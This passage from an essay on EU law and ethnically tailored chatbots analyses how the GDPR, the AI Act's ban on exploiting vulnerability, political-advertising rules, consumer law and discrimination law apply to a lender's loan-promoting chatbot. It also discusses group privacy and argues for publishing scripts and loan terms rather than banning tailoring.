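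A chatbot that infers each visitor's ethnicity, say from a surname, is using personal data to evaluate a person. Article 9 of the GDPR also gives extra protection to special categories of data, including those that reveal ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or health. Companies may process these only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the protection extends to data that reveal such facts indirectly. A lender that addresses a community through its website can therefore avoid rules that would apply if it identified members of that community by their names, even if its chatbot said the same things to them.

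In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person it relates to. This would take more anonymous conversations out of the GDPR's scope.

### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or "a specific group of persons" due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies whether or not the system uses personal data, but only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

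Ethnicity isn't on the list, but the Act's preamble gives ethnic and religious minorities, and people in extreme poverty, as examples of people whose social or economic situation may make them easier to exploit. A lawyer could therefore argue that Article 5 covers the loan chatbot, and would then have to prove three things.

The first is that the chatbot exploits a vulnerability. Having no access to ordinary bank credit might count as one, and so might knowing little about local interest rates, but caring about one's parents does not. The lender's case is weaker if it chose the community because its members lacked bank credit or knew little about local rates.

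Material distortion is harder to prove. The lender could cite the experiments described earlier, which found that adapting a message to a label usually adds little to a good generic one. The lawyer would do better to challenge the whole sales conversation, for instance by arguing that it presents refusing the loan as abandoning one's parents. According to the preamble, ordinary advertising that complies with the law isn't in itself harmful manipulation, so an appeal to family feeling alone would probably be legal.

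Whether a chatbot that promotes loans causes significant harm depends mostly on the loan. Even if the chatbot used exactly the same words, unaffordable debt could count as significant harm, while a fairly priced loan that the borrower can repay would not.

In May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and to ban systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Neither change alters the test for the loan chatbot. Software that assesses creditworthiness counts as high-risk, but a chatbot that only sells the loan doesn't.

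### Political advertising and consumer law

The EU's regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, doesn't cover a chatbot that promotes a loan to a particular community. If a political party used the same chatbot to win that community's votes, the party would probably have to label the messages and identify who paid for them, whether or not it used any personal data.

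The regulation's limits on targeting are stricter but narrower. A campaign may use personal data to select an online audience only if it collected the data from the people concerned and they explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. It may never use special categories of personal data to profile people. These limits apply only to techniques that process personal data, so they do not cover a script written for everyone who visits a community website.

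A party that bought adverts on a platform would have less freedom. The regulation also covers delivery techniques that use personal data to decide who sees an advert, as Meta's system did in the experiment with travel adverts. Meta and Google stopped selling political adverts in the EU around the time the rules took effect.

Older consumer law may suit the lender's case better than any of these. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that are contrary to professional diligence and distort consumers' economic behaviour. When a business aims a practice at a particular group, the test is the likely effect on the group's average member, so no profile is necessary. The difficulty is that group members vary, and a sales pitch that leaves the average member unmoved could still seriously harm the minority who feel the duty most strongly.

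### Privacy for groups

The gap between the two lenders illustrates a problem that Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot discuss in *Group Privacy* (2017). Data protection law gives individuals the right to see their data, correct it and object to its use. But an organisation can affect people by acting on what it knows about their group without identifying any of them, and then nobody has a file to inspect. Floridi compares this to fishing for a shoal rather than for a particular sardine. On this view, the law should protect groups as well as their members.

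It's unclear who would exercise a group's right. The churchgoers who helped design a health agent disagreed about how much scripture it should use, and people interviewed about sexual-health chatbots disagreed about whether ethnicity should be a factor at all. A community organisation that consented to the loan chatbot, or refused it, would overrule some of the people it represented. Groups assembled by an algorithm, such as people who respond to a certain kind of advert, have no organisation to represent them, and their members don't know they belong to a group.

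*Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising* (Wachter, 2020) examines platforms that sort people by presumed interests, such as an interest in a minority's culture, instead of by ethnicity. A platform can then deny that it holds sensitive data, although the sorting may have much the same effect as sorting by ethnicity. Wachter's proposed solution is to use discrimination law, which in Europe can also protect people who suffer because of their association with a group. This approach avoids the question of who speaks for the group.

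In the leading case, which did not involve profiling, a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters about six metres up, out of reach, in a district where most residents were Roma. A shopkeeper there who wasn't Roma complained, and in 2015 the Court of Justice held that the ban on ethnic discrimination could protect her too. Similarly, if a lender charged more on a website aimed at one ethnic community than it did elsewhere, any customer who paid the higher price might have a claim, without proving their ethnicity or the lender's knowledge of it. But if the price is the same everywhere and only the sales argument differs, it is hard to say that anyone has been treated worse, so discrimination law protects people less well from tailored persuasion than from worse terms.

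### What a ban would also stop

A law could close the gap by banning commercial or political agents from adapting to ethnic groups at all. The main objection is that such a ban is hard to confine to bad uses. The chatbot that invites Black women to book mammograms uses the same technique as the loan chatbot, and so does Gia, which explains a genetic risk that mostly affects people of African ancestry. A ban with an exception for health would still stop a credit union from explaining cheap loans to immigrants in terms they recognise, and might prohibit translation alone.

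Defenders of group privacy can reply that good intentions aren't enough to justify adapting an agent to a group. Some of the women who saw the mammogram chatbot found its character insulting, and people advising on Gia wanted information without a campaign. Health services also make mistakes about groups, and their members have no more control over a well-meant stereotype than over a commercial one.

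That is a good reason to let people see and refuse adapted versions, but a weak reason to ban them. The harm in the loan case comes mainly from an expensive debt and pressure that makes it hard to refuse, and a law can address both directly, as Article 5 is meant to do. Such a law is hard to enforce because a regulator has to learn that the chatbot exists, and the customers most affected may never compare what it tells them with what the lender tells other people.

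The law could make this easier by requiring the lender to publish the terms of the loan, each version of the script and the group each version is for. If a language model writes the sentences, the lender would publish the model's instructions in place of the script. A screening programme would lose little by doing the same.
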